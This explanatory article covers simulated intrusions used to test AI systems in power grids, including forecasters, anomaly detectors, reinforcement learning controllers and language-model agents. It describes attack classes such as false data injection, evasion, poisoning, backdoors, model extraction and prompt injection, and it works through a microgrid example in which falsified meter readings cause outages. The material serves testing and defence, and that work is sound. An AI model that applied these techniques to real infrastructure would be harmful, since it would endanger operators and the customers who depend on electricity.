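# Simulated Cyber Intrusions as a Test of AI Systems in Energy Infrastructure

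## What is an intrusion simulation, and which AI systems in the energy supply does it test?

An intrusion simulation is a controlled attack on a system to test how it fails and what would prevent the failure. The attacker may be a team of people, a script or another computer model, and the test usually runs on a simulator or in a laboratory, away from the live grid. The simulations described here target the artificial intelligence (AI) that power companies now use to forecast demand, spot faults, advise control-room staff and, in a few places, operate equipment. The tester corrupts the AI's input or training data, then measures which lines overload, how far the voltage strays and how many customers lose electricity.

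Unlike an intrusion simulation, a vulnerability scan only checks computers against a catalogue of known software flaws. It can find none even when a company's forecasting model is easy to mislead. Reliability tests come closer because they examine the physical grid. Engineers remove a line or a generator from a model of the network and check that the rest can carry the load. But an attacker, unlike an ordinary equipment failure, can target the line and hour that would do the most damage, and can also hide the loss. Accuracy tests, the usual way to evaluate a machine-learning model, compare its answers with known results on data it wasn't trained on. They measure average performance under ordinary conditions, so a demand forecaster with a small average error may still go badly wrong on an input built to mislead it.

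### How operators run a grid

Electricity generation and consumption have to match at every moment. The grid's frequency shows whether they do. In Europe it should stay at 50 hertz, and it drops when customers draw more power than the plants supply. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, published by the Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid, Steiner attributes imbalances to poor weather or consumption forecasts, short-term changes at power plants and exceptional flows in the international grid. Operators correct these imbalances with control energy, generation or consumption that they can raise or lower at short notice.

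To do this, they need to know the state of a network too large for anyone to watch directly. Sensors in substations measure voltages, currents and power flows and report which switches are open. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects these measurements and sends commands back to the equipment. SCADA is part of operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical machinery.

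Some grid measurements arrive late, some are slightly off, and parts of the grid have no sensor at all. The control centre therefore runs a state estimation, which infers the voltages and flows across the whole grid by finding the values that best fit all the readings together. A companion check, bad data detection, compares each reading with the value the estimate implies and rejects readings that fit too poorly. This works well against a broken meter, whose reading conflicts with those of nearby meters, but false readings that are consistent with one another can pass.

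Operators work from the resulting picture. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 industry panel, describes their job as making sense of alarms, weather and prices, deciding with the help of forecasts and simulations, and then switching lines, dispatching power plants and reporting. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, divides the same work by time into scheduling the next day, making adjustments during the day and handling emergencies. If an attacker induces an error, staff have hours to notice it in the next day's schedule, but perhaps no time to notice it in a switching command.

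### Where AI sits between the sensor and the office

Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which sorts computers into levels by their distance from the physical process. In December 2025, nine government agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued the joint guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which places typical AI uses on these levels. The table follows that scheme and includes examples of power grid equipment where they help.

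| Purdue level | What belongs there | Typical role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, circuit breakers, other equipment that touches the process | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units in substations | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
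| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, operations support | Prediction of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and enterprise systems | Language models and AI agents for workflows, analysis of combined office and plant data |

Predictive models are thus mostly found at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Attackers can reach office systems more easily because these systems exchange documents and messages with the outside world, but a model there usually cannot control a circuit breaker directly. A model in a local controller is harder to reach but much closer to the equipment.

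### Four kinds of AI system and what their errors do

Forecasting systems predict demand, wind, sunshine, river flow or prices. At a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants in Sichuan, an AI platform launched in July 2026 handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). An official at the operating company told the agency that a large model had cut the time needed to prepare a river-inflow forecast and operating plan from one or two hours to about ten minutes, and had raised forecast accuracy by around 5 percent. Operators schedule power plants based on such forecasts, so if the model predicts too little demand, they commit too few plants and hold too little reserve. Expensive control energy can usually fill the gap, but when reserves are already short, the operator may have to disconnect customers to keep the frequency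 up.

Anomaly detectors watch measurements or network traffic for signs of a fault or an attack. A detector that misses a real event leaves an overheating transformer running or an intruder undisturbed. False alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns, and CISA and its partner agencies warn that such alarms also distract operators and lead them into errors. An attacker could exploit either weakness, by suppressing the detector's alarms or by triggering so many false ones that staff stop believing them.

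A reinforcement learning (RL) agent is a program that learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. Researchers have trained such agents to hold voltages within limits, for example by adjusting equipment that regulates voltage. An agent's errors affect this equipment directly. The agent may raise a voltage that is already too high, and devices that protect themselves by disconnecting can then make the disturbance worse. In 2024, *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* described the method as promising in simulation and underexplored in real operation. Two years later, the gap between simulation and real operation had narrowed less than the general progress of AI might suggest. *A-CPES* (2026), a proposed reference framework for AI agents in energy systems, still describes RL and language models as tools that each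 do one designated job, with neither running the whole cycle of grid operation.

Language-model assistants answer questions, summarise alarms, check documents and draft recommendations. Some of them are AI agents. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or using a software tool, updates its memory and begins again. Errors can accumulate because each pass builds on the one before, and some actions are irreversible. A wrong answer from a plain chatbot affects the grid only if an engineer follows it, but an agent with access to control systems could act on the same error itself, for example by opening a switch.

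An IEEE task force lists similar consequences. In *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) match each use of machine learning in power systems with what a successful attack on it could cause. Attacks on forecasting could lead to faulty generation schedules, those on security monitoring to undetected attacks, those on autonomous control to destabilising actions, and those on operator assistants to wrong recommendations. They add predictive maintenance, where an attack on the model could send crews to healthy equipment or leave a failing part in service.

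### How much control AI has today

In practice, these systems differ in whether a person stands between the output and the equipment. Advisory systems produce a forecast, a warning or a proposal, and a person decides what to do, while other systems send commands themselves. Most of the documented systems in control rooms are still advisory. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* counts GridOptions, a tool at the transmission operator TenneT, among the first AI-based decision aids in control rooms, and notes that these tools still only assist, with recommendations going one way, to the operator. *The Volta programme*, from Britain's system operator NESO, describes the operator's most ambitious project, the Grand Optimiser, as an architecture still in design. It is meant to improve the instructions that go to power stations, wind farms and batteries.

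The pressure to go further comes from the need for faster decisions. AI4REALNET (2026), a European project on AI assistants for critical infrastructure, argues that conventional tools give sound decisions based on physics but can be too slow for some real-time actions, such as rerouting power by changing how the lines connect.

Swissgrid has already automated one such decision. Its Optimizer Autopilot predicts how much control energy the Swiss grid will soon need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval. According to Steiner, the tool began as a decision aid, but sceptical operators used it so little that the company brought interns into the control centre to raise its usage rate. The team put the fully automatic version into operation between January and May 2025. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

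The Autopilot's freedom is limited, though. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* explains that the company first uses a slower type of reserve, mFRR, and saves a faster automatic type, aFRR, for critical situations. If false data led the AI to expect a surplus when a shortage was coming, it would activate the slower reserve in the wrong direction, and the faster reserve would have to make up both the original shortage and the AI's mistake. An intrusion simulation, unlike an accuracy test, can show whether enough of the faster reserve would be left to cover a real power plant failure in the same minutes.

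The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) uses an AI system that advises its staff. *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025) reports that CAISO began a pilot in 2025 that applied large language models to requests for planned maintenance. By 2026 the system was in production. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built it, says that each night it analyses more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes, a review that used to take about 40 hours of analyst time. Human reviewers see the evidence and keep final authority. The vendor's figures measure speed, but not how often reviewers overrule the system or what happens when its source documents are false. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* adds that the system's developers eventually expect to have hundreds of agents on the same infrastructure, which would give an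 attacker many more places to start.

Shenzhen's distribution grid falls somewhere in between. A large model named Lingxi completed its first year there in September 2026, according to *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). The dispatch centre receives 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals a day. Lingxi filters them first, and the number that a dispatcher watches has fallen from an average of 750 a day to fewer than 50. The model also checks switching orders in ten-odd seconds, a task that took a person about half an hour, and since early 2026 it has helped restore supply automatically after faults. Its load forecasts feed the city's virtual power plant, a pool of chargers, air conditioners and batteries that the grid can call on together. The virtual power plant is activated immediately when the forecast shows a risk of overload.

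Lingxi also shows how an AI system that only advises can still affect how the grid is run. A dispatcher keeps formal authority over the grid, but cannot overrule the filtering of an alarm that never appeared on the screen. CISA raises the same concern in its guidance, warning that operators who rely on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The guidance also places language models mainly on the business network, whereas a large model that screens alarms for a dispatcher works much closer to the equipment.

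### Deceiving an AI on an intact network

Ordinary network security looks for broken rules, such as a stolen password, a malicious program or a message in the wrong format. An attack on an AI may break none of the rules that the network checks. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe an attacker who sits between two devices and changes the values inside a message but not its format, and another who replays genuine measurements from an hour earlier. In both cases every device responds and every message is well-formed, but the AI receives a false picture of the grid and acts on it as it was trained to. Some data also come from outside the company's network, so an attacker who compromises a weather service can mislead a forecasting AI without touching the utility's computers.

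A compromised AI can be just as hard to recognise, because it may keep running with only small errors. If a model's forecasts run 3 percent low on hot afternoons, staff may blame an unusually hot summer, or the accuracy that models normally lose as equipment and customer habits change. Records may not reveal the cause either. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Saman Zonouz's laboratory at Georgia Tech has shown in several studies that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems. In Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), Zonouz concludes that the grid must be able to keep operating safely when its AI fails or is compromised, since nobody can build an AI to which this never happens.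 That is a reason to judge a simulated attack by its effect on the energy supply and to treat the model's error as an intermediate measurement.

Testers sort the attacks by what the attacker touches. False data injection replaces true measurements with false ones and threatens conventional software as much as AI. The other classes aim at the model:

- In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a small change to the input of a trained model, chosen so that the model errs.
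- Poisoning corrupts the data or the reward signal from which a model learns, so that the fault is already inside when the company installs it.
- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only in the presence of a chosen trigger, which means that routine tests without the trigger will find nothing.
- Model extraction builds a copy of a model by observing its answers; it disturbs nothing by itself, but the attacker can rehearse other attacks on the copy.
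- Prompt injection places text in a language model's input so that the model treats it as instructions.

The last of these needs no access to measurements or training data. An assistant could read the text in a maintenance request from another company as part of its normal work.

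## How is a simulated intrusion designed?

Testers do most of the design on paper. They name the decision the AI makes and the physical harm a wrong decision could cause. They describe the attacker, choose where the attacker gets in and limit what the attacker may change there. Then they simulate the same days with no disturbance, again with random faults, and again under deliberate attack. Comparing the runs separates the harm an attacker adds from the AI's ordinary errors and from its sensitivity to bad data of any kind. After a repair, the testers run the attack again.

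### The decision and the harm

A test needs a decision narrow enough to simulate. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) chose congestion management, which means keeping power flows within what the lines can carry. In their scenario, a dispatcher checks the network every five minutes, and an AI recommends remedies such as connecting the lines differently or changing the output of power plants. They want to prevent a complete grid failure, so one of their measures is the number of five-minute steps that the simulated grid keeps running.

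Testers who only count wrong decisions can misjudge how harmful an attack is. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked a reinforcement learning agent that charges and discharges one building's battery, in a simulator that uses recorded data from Californian homes. Their simplest attack changed the agent's action for nearly every observation but had a relatively small effect on electricity consumption, because a slightly different charging rate does little damage. When they steered the agent towards the worst possible action each time, consumption more than tripled.

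The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, attacked an RL agent that keeps voltages within limits by setting inverters, capacitor banks, voltage regulators and batteries. They compared an attack that computes its false readings in one step with one that refines them over 20 steps. The one-step attack lowered the agent's reward from -7.11 to -23.34, while the refined attack lowered it only to -19.96. But the refined attack caused 5,437 voltage violations, compared with 3,000 for the one-step attack and 650 in the undisturbed run. The reward also counts power losses and device switching, so a tester who ranked the attacks by reward would have chosen the one that caused fewer voltage violations.

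### The threat model

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. It determines what a result means, since an AI that withstands one altered meter may fail when an attacker controls ten.

The goal is what the attacker wants to happen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes attacks that make an AI unavailable, attacks that make it give wrong outputs and attacks that extract private information. For a grid test, the goal must be more specific, such as overloading a particular line or emptying a battery before the evening peak.

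Access describes what the attacker can control or query. In NIST's scheme, an attacker may control training data, its labels, the model's parameters, its source code or the data it receives in operation. An attacker with less access can only send the model queries and observe the answers. Access is separate from knowledge, since an attacker may be able to read a model's parameters but not change them, or falsify a meter's readings without knowing anything about the model that uses them.

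The budget sets numerical limits on how far each reading may deviate from its true value, how many readings the attacker may alter and for how long, and sometimes how many queries the attacker may send.

Testers can derive all this from the system or from known attackers. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) starts from the system. In its method for self-controlling nuclear reactors, testers list the components and functions of the control system, work out how someone could subvert each one, and only then consider what sort of attacker could do it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends profiles of real attackers, built from threat intelligence and the system's own records. It criticises red teams, the people who play the attacker in a test, for attacking AI models without an explicit threat model and for ignoring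 easier ways to do the same damage. Working from the system can reveal attacks that nobody has tried yet, while attacker profiles help a team with limited time choose which attacks to simulate.

Sinha and colleagues also want the red team and the host organisation to agree on rules of engagement before the test. These rules set the test's scope, the threat model, what the team must not do and how it reports its findings.

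### What the attacker knows

In a white-box test, the attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals. The tester can then calculate how a small change in each reading would shift the output, and push all the readings in the most harmful direction at once. This gives an upper bound on the harm that any attacker with the same access and budget could do. Broda-Milian and colleagues call this bound the "risk ceiling". They consider an attacker with full knowledge realistic, because a model can leak from a backup server or through an employee.

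In practice, a search gives only a lower bound on this ceiling, because a better search may find a more harmful input. Chung and Zhang's two attacks used the same knowledge and the same limit on each voltage reading, but the refined attack caused almost twice as many violations as the one-step attack. If they had tested only the one-step attack, they would have put the ceiling far too low.

A black-box test is closer to the situation of an outside attacker, who has little or no knowledge of the model and can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a way to test against the worst case. A common black-box method is to extract a copy of the model, attack the copy with white-box methods and hope that the same false readings also work on the original. When Broda-Milian and colleagues tried this with a copy trained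 on the agent's past observations and actions, electricity use rose significantly, but they had to distort the readings more than in the white-box attack to get a similar effect.

The label "black-box" covers very different attackers, though. One of Tjhay and colleagues' attackers doesn't know the model's parameters but can raise or lower each reading slightly and observe how the AI's score for its top-scoring action changes. Few outsiders could do that to a control-room system. Many real attackers fall between the extremes. They may know the type of model but not its parameters, for example. NIST calls these cases gray-box.

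Running both tests therefore helps. If an AI fails the white-box test but passes the black-box test, its safety depends on keeping the model secret, so the operator has to protect the model file as carefully as the control network.

### The entry point and the route to it

The entry point is where the test inserts the attack. Tjhay and colleagues chose the AI's input. They reasoned that the model and its reward function are in secure IT systems, where staff can quickly restore or retrain them, and that the systems carrying out the AI's actions are well protected. Measurements, by contrast, are often missing or wrong even without an attacker.

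Testers also have to choose where on the data path to change a reading. If they change it at the meter, the false value has to pass bad data detection before it reaches the AI. If they change it just before the AI, they skip that check and have to justify assuming the value would have passed. Tjhay and colleagues intercept the AI's input and limit changes to 10%, relying on an earlier paper's statement that state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size.

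Testers can avoid overlooking an entry point by using two public catalogues from MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government. One of these, ATT&CK, describes how attackers get into and move through computer networks. Its part on industrial control systems lists 12 tactics, or intermediate aims of an attacker. They begin with getting into the network and include moving between machines, manipulating the physical process and preventing safety functions and operators from responding. That last aim is easy to forget in a test of an AI, but the harm often depends on whether conventional automation or manual control can still take over from the AI. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release describes 78 techniques for industrial systems, and MITRE placed its new AI-focused techniques in the part on business networks.

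The companion catalogue, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), covers attacks on AI. Its 16 tactics include gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy. MITRE also grades each technique by how well established it is. Altering input data by hand has the highest grade, "realized", meaning real attackers have used it. White-box optimisation of the input has the middle grade, "demonstrated". This gives a tester with time for only one attack a reason to alter the data by hand.

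A test needs both catalogues because an attack on a grid AI involves both breaking into the network and fooling the model. False readings that fool a model in the laboratory matter little if nobody can get them to the model, and a network test that ends when the red team reaches the AI's server does not show what false data would do to the power supply. Red teams have tended to cover only one of these. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cyber red teams. None of the conventional teams reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI teams reported scanning a network or exploiting ordinary software flaws. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends planning the attack on the AI as a chain of ATLAS techniques and taking the surrounding steps, such as the misuse of stolen passwords, from ATT&CK.

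Even together, the catalogues are incomplete. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) names five kinds of attack that ATLAS did not list at the time, including one that flips bits in a computer's memory. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, is a useful third list. It sorts 12 types of attack by whether they target training, the model, its input or its output, and gives the access each requires. But it leaves out the theft of a model through a flaw in a network device, which is the kind of step ATT&CK covers.

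MITRE has begun to turn its AI catalogue into attacks that testers can run. Its first scripted scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and it plans to connect the scenarios to Caldera, its software for imitating attackers (MITRE, 2026).

### Limits on the attack

A simulated intrusion needs a limit on how much the tester can change the AI's readings. This is usually a maximum deviation per reading, such as the 10% that Tjhay and colleagues use. Without a limit, the tester could replace every reading with data from a different grid. Almost any AI would then fail, and its wrong answer would prove little.

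A cap on size alone can still allow readings that a simple check would catch. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that a carefully limited attack could produce readings whose overall distribution did not differ significantly from the genuine one, but the jumps from one reading to the next revealed the attack. If the operator monitors such jumps, the test should limit them as well, or it will exaggerate what an attacker could do unnoticed.

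### Baseline, random faults and attack

The baseline run shows how the AI performs without an attack. Weather, demand and equipment failures must be the same in the later runs, or the effect of a storm could be mistaken for that of an attack. Testers repeat the runs because results from a single day are weak evidence. Tjhay and colleagues averaged results across 35 simulated periods of up to four weeks each.

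The random-fault run is a control that shows how much harm bad data does when no attacker has chosen it. In Tjhay and colleagues' version, a program that imitates failures of SCADA or state estimation picks a reading at random and either sets it to zero or multiplies it by a random factor. Each fault lasts half an hour on average. If the AI does badly in this run, the operator has a reliability problem even without an attacker.

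Random faults cannot replace a deliberate attack. Chung and Zhang criticise earlier studies for testing only with random disturbances, which don't exploit the weaknesses of the AI or the grid. Tjhay and colleagues' results show how large the resulting error can be. With a 20% chance of a new fault at every step, the grid survived about 95% as long as in the baseline, but it survived less than 30% as long under an attacker that had learned by trial and reward when and what to alter.

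One weakness of this comparison is that the attackers had different limits. The learned attacker could keep its changes within 10%, but it could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number. A third attacker altered the readings at every step but always stayed within 10%, and the grid survived more than 90% as long as in the baseline. Part of the learned attacker's success may therefore come from its looser limits and not from better timing. To measure the effect of skill alone, testers have to give every attacker the same limits.

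Testers should also set the pass mark before the first run, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose one that the system meets. Tjhay and colleagues propose formal metrics of robustness and resilience but leave the thresholds for later work with decision-makers. The grid operator and the regulator, more than the tester, should decide how many lost kilowatt-hours are acceptable.

### Repair and retest

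A repair can change the AI or its surroundings. Chung and Zhang retrain their voltage controller on attacked data. After the first 1,000 of 9,000 training rounds, they replace genuine readings with the attack's false ones half of the time. They wait because strong attacks at the start make learning unstable. A simpler change helped in Broda-Milian and colleagues' older battery test, where an agent that chose from a fixed set of charging rates suffered about a quarter of the damage done to one that could choose any rate.

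The retest has to include an attacker who knows about the repair. NIST counts such adaptive attacks among white-box attacks. If the testers repeat only the old attack, they learn only whether the repair stops that attack, and a new one might get around it. They also repeat the baseline, since a repair that makes the AI overcautious costs money every day, even when no one attacks.

### A worked example: the battery of a microgrid

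This example uses illustrative figures for a fictional microgrid, a local network with solar panels, a battery and a connection to the main grid. At three every afternoon, when the battery holds its full 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), an AI decides how much to sell by five, while prices are high. From five until nine, customers draw 600 kilowatts (kW), but the connection can carry only 500. The battery has to supply the other 100 kW for four hours, which takes 400 kWh. If it runs empty, some customers lose power. The harm is the energy they need but don't get.

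The AI forecasts the evening's demand from 16 readings of one load meter, taken every 15 minutes since eleven. For simplicity, the forecast is exact when the readings are right, and it is proportional to their average. The AI keeps enough energy to meet the forecast demand, plus a reserve of 100 kWh.

The attacker's goal is to cut off customers in the evening. For the whole afternoon, the attacker can alter this one meter's readings on their way to the AI by up to 10% in either direction. The attacker has seen past readings and battery schedules but not the model. The matching ATT&CK entry is MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), which covers false reports from field devices. The matching ATLAS entry is the manual modification of input data.

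Before the first run, the testers and the operator agree on two conditions for a pass. No attack within the budget may leave customers more than 10 kWh short in an evening, and no repair may reduce the battery's undisturbed sales by more than 5%.

| Run | Forecast demand (kW) | Energy kept (kWh) | Shortfall (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 600 | 500 | 0 |
| Random faults: new error at each reading | close to 600 | close to 500 | 0 on nearly every evening |
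| Random faults: same error all afternoon | 540 to 660 | 260 to 740 | 20 on average |
| Attack: readings 10% too low | 540 | 260 | 140 |
| Retest with a larger reserve | 540 | 400 | 0 |
| Retest with a second measurement | 582 | 428 | 0 |

The testers use two kinds of random fault as controls, both with errors of up to 10%. When each reading has its own error, the errors largely cancel out over the afternoon and the reserve covers the rest. When the meter is off by the same random amount all afternoon, customers run short on about 29% of evenings. If the testers had used only the first kind, they would have missed that an ordinary badly calibrated meter can cause outages.

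The attacker lowers every reading by 10%, and the forecast falls from 600 to 540 kW. The battery only has to cover demand above 500 kW, and this part falls from 100 to 40 kW, so a 10% error in the reading becomes a 60% error in the energy that the AI sets aside for the evening. The AI keeps 160 kWh plus the reserve and sells the rest. Customers go without 140 kWh, and the system fails the test. This shortfall is seven times the average under a badly calibrated meter, because the attacker produces the worst error every day. A white-box run would add little here, since the attacker has only one reading to alter and can learn the only harmful direction from past schedules.

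The first repair raises the reserve from 100 to 240 kWh. It stops the attack but cuts undisturbed sales by 28%, from 500 to 360 kWh, so it fails the second condition. The second repair uses an independent measurement, which MITRE recommends for detecting false reports. The microgrid's load must equal the combined power from the main grid, solar panels and battery. If the load meter's reading differs from this sum by more than 3%, the AI uses the sum. This repair leaves undisturbed sales unchanged.

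In the retest, the attacker knows about the check and lowers the readings by just 3%. The AI keeps 428 kWh, enough to cover the 400 kWh needed that evening, so the system passes. This result applies to an attacker who controls one meter. An attacker who could also falsify the meter on the main connection, so that the sum agreed with the false load, could again lower the forecast by 10% and leave customers 140 kWh short.

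## Where are the tests run, and who plays the attacker?

A spreadsheet is enough for the microgrid example, where the outcome depends on one meter, one battery and one forecast. To test a real product, testers also need the AI model itself, a grid for it to act on and, in the most demanding cases, real equipment. More realistic tests cost more, so it makes sense to try thousands of attacks in a cheap environment and repeat only the most harmful ones in an expensive one.

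| Environment | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model-only platform | Wrong outputs, leaks of private data | Effect of the error on the power supply |
| Grid simulator | Overloads, voltage violations and power cuts, over many runs | The attacker's route through the network, quirks of real devices |
| Digital twin | Weak points of one particular plant or network | Changes at the site since the last update of the twin |
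| Cyber range | The route through computers and networks to the AI | Physical response of real equipment |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delays, missing functions and safety limits of real devices | Effects that appear only in a large network |
| Full-scale test grid | Behaviour of complete equipment at operating voltage | Destructive events, the variety of a national grid |

### From a model alone to a simulated grid

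In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, a platform for utilities, grid operators, vendors and research institutions to test AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model that supports grid operation or planning and run adversarial tests on it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose private data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker compromises it. A utility can use them to see how much more robust one product is than another. In July the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced a related testbed, Stormbreaker, for language models and AI agents.

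The department has published Mjölnir's aims but no test results. It promises that the platform will show how attacks would affect energy applications, but does not explain how the platform calculates those effects. The calculation matters because a small error can have a much larger effect on the power supply, as in the microgrid example.

Users also need access to the model they want to upload. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, observe that small utilities often buy AI inside finished products and lack the bargaining power to get vendors to change them. A vendor may well also refuse to share its model. Large utilities can try out several products in their own testbeds or with research institutions, but small ones have little room to experiment.

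A grid simulator calculates the voltages and power flows that result from an AI's decisions. Some simulators are free, such as OpenDSS for local distribution networks and Grid2Op for AI controllers. Researchers can use standard test networks to compare results. A test can't reveal kinds of harm that the simulator doesn't represent.

Siemens ran into this problem when it played the attacker in SPADES, a US project that developed an AI controller for solar and battery systems. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage (SPADES)* (2023), the company had planned to look for attacks that caused voltage oscillations and power cuts, among other effects. It gave up on oscillations because the simulator, OpenDSS, is weak at calculating fast dynamics. It set power cuts aside because it would first have had to add protective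 devices to the model and coordinate them. The search then concentrated on voltage imbalance and the power factor at the substation. Local grids deliver alternating current over three conductors, called phases, and motors can overheat when the voltages of the phases differ. The power factor falls when more of the current does no useful work. The search would have missed an attack that cut power to a street without affecting either measure.

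A digital twin replaces the standard test network with a model of a particular site. The nuclear plant simulators in Spirito and colleagues' 2022 study serve a similar purpose. For SPADES, the US National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA) built the controller into its simulation tool. A utility can upload a model of its own network to the tool and choose an attack, but the tool lacked the computing power to train a new controller for each network. In June 2023, the most practical solution was to send the specifications to Lawrence Berkeley, which would train the controller on its high-performance computers.

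Siemens also added the computer network to the model of the power network. The combined model records which routers and firewalls lie between the control centre and each inverter, the device that connects solar panels or a battery to the grid. A simulated attacker must therefore break in somewhere and work towards a target, as a real one would. But the route exists only as a diagram in which each step uses up a set amount of the attacker's resources, and no real software runs on the simulated devices.

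### Ranges, laboratory hardware and a full-scale grid

A cyber range lets testers attack working copies of computers and network devices. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) runs one as part of Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems (ARIES). The range combines simulated power systems with emulated networks, and ARIES can also connect real devices. Red teams can attack AI models in isolation on the range, according to NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*.

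The main project that tests AI in this way continues SPADES. Lawrence Berkeley, Siemens, NRECA's research arm, Cornell Tech and NLR are developing AI tools that detect and counter attacks on groups of small energy systems, such as rooftop solar panels and batteries. As of February 2026, NLR and Cornell Tech were still developing a structured method for red teams and developers to find flaws in these tools together, and NLR planned to run the hardware tests in a second phase. NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* describes several more projects on the range, including a detector of cyberattacks on hydropower plants. Both accounts describe aims and methods but don't report how any AI model performed against a red team.

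ARIES also has equipment for tests with real power. *Data Center Power Systems* (Wallen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists two grid simulators with capacities of 20 and 7 megavolt-amperes. Unlike the OpenDSS software, these machines supply real equipment with an artificial grid voltage. The team uses the facility to check, for example, whether equipment keeps running through a voltage disturbance. Testers could also use such a machine to see whether a real inverter disconnects when a deceived AI sends it a harmful command.

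SPADES ran a partial version of such a test in 2022. The team modelled a storm on Ocracoke Island in North Carolina, which depends on a single power line to the mainland. When the line fails, a battery supplies customers until a diesel generator can take over. In the simulated attack, someone shuts down all the batteries on one phase, causing a large voltage imbalance. The AI responds by making the remaining batteries supply or absorb reactive power, which does no net work but raises or lowers the voltage.

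Rooftop solar panels and Tesla Powerwall batteries at Lawrence Berkeley provided live measurements for a simulated network. The defence relied on batteries adjusting their reactive power on command, which these Powerwalls couldn't do, so the team simulated that step too. The team would have missed this obstacle in a pure simulation. In a second experiment, the AI lowered the imbalance by about one percentage point while the batteries reduced the island's peak demand, and it didn't disturb that service. The experiments therefore support the AI's calculations under real sunshine and battery use, but they don't show whether a real battery would carry out the commands in time.

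Some AI systems have reached field trials. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* reports that an AI voltage control moved from simulation to laboratory hardware and then to two sites in Lubbock, Texas. Sandia presents this as a demonstration of the control in operation and does not mention a simulated attack on it. Sandia's *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence* describes another trial, in which its researchers connected small computers running an AI attack detector to a test site of the Public Service Company of New Mexico.

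The most realistic facility is a complete power grid at Idaho National Laboratory that researchers can stress without cutting off customers. It has 16 miles (26 km) of transmission line and up to 32 miles (51 km) of distribution line that staff can rearrange (Himmelstein, 2022, *Test bed to bolster grid resiliency and security*). It can operate at up to 138 kilovolts, a common voltage for regional transmission in the United States, and has its own command centre.

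In 2025 the laboratory launched Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR), an initiative to test AI on this grid. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, reports that many vendors at the initiative's first workshop acknowledged that they had no systematic way to assess the risks of their AI products. The laboratory and its industry partners then started AMARANTH, a project on the safety and resilience of AI in the grid, funded by the Department of Energy. TAIGR is voluntary and is modelled on an existing government programme that examines industrial control equipment for vulnerabilities. TAIGR's working groups are to develop the test procedures.

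Idaho has not published results of an attack on an AI system on the test grid. Since the launch, it has mainly published analysis and advice. Stewart and colleagues analyze what could go wrong with each use of AI, and *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) guides utilities through adopting AI. SPADES, which ended in 2023, is still the best US source of measured results.

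### Human red teams and scripts

Experts have traditionally planned simulated attacks by hand. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) describes this as slow, expensive and limited by the number of qualified people. Attacks on energy systems are even harder to plan because the team has to understand computer networks, control systems and the physics of the equipment.

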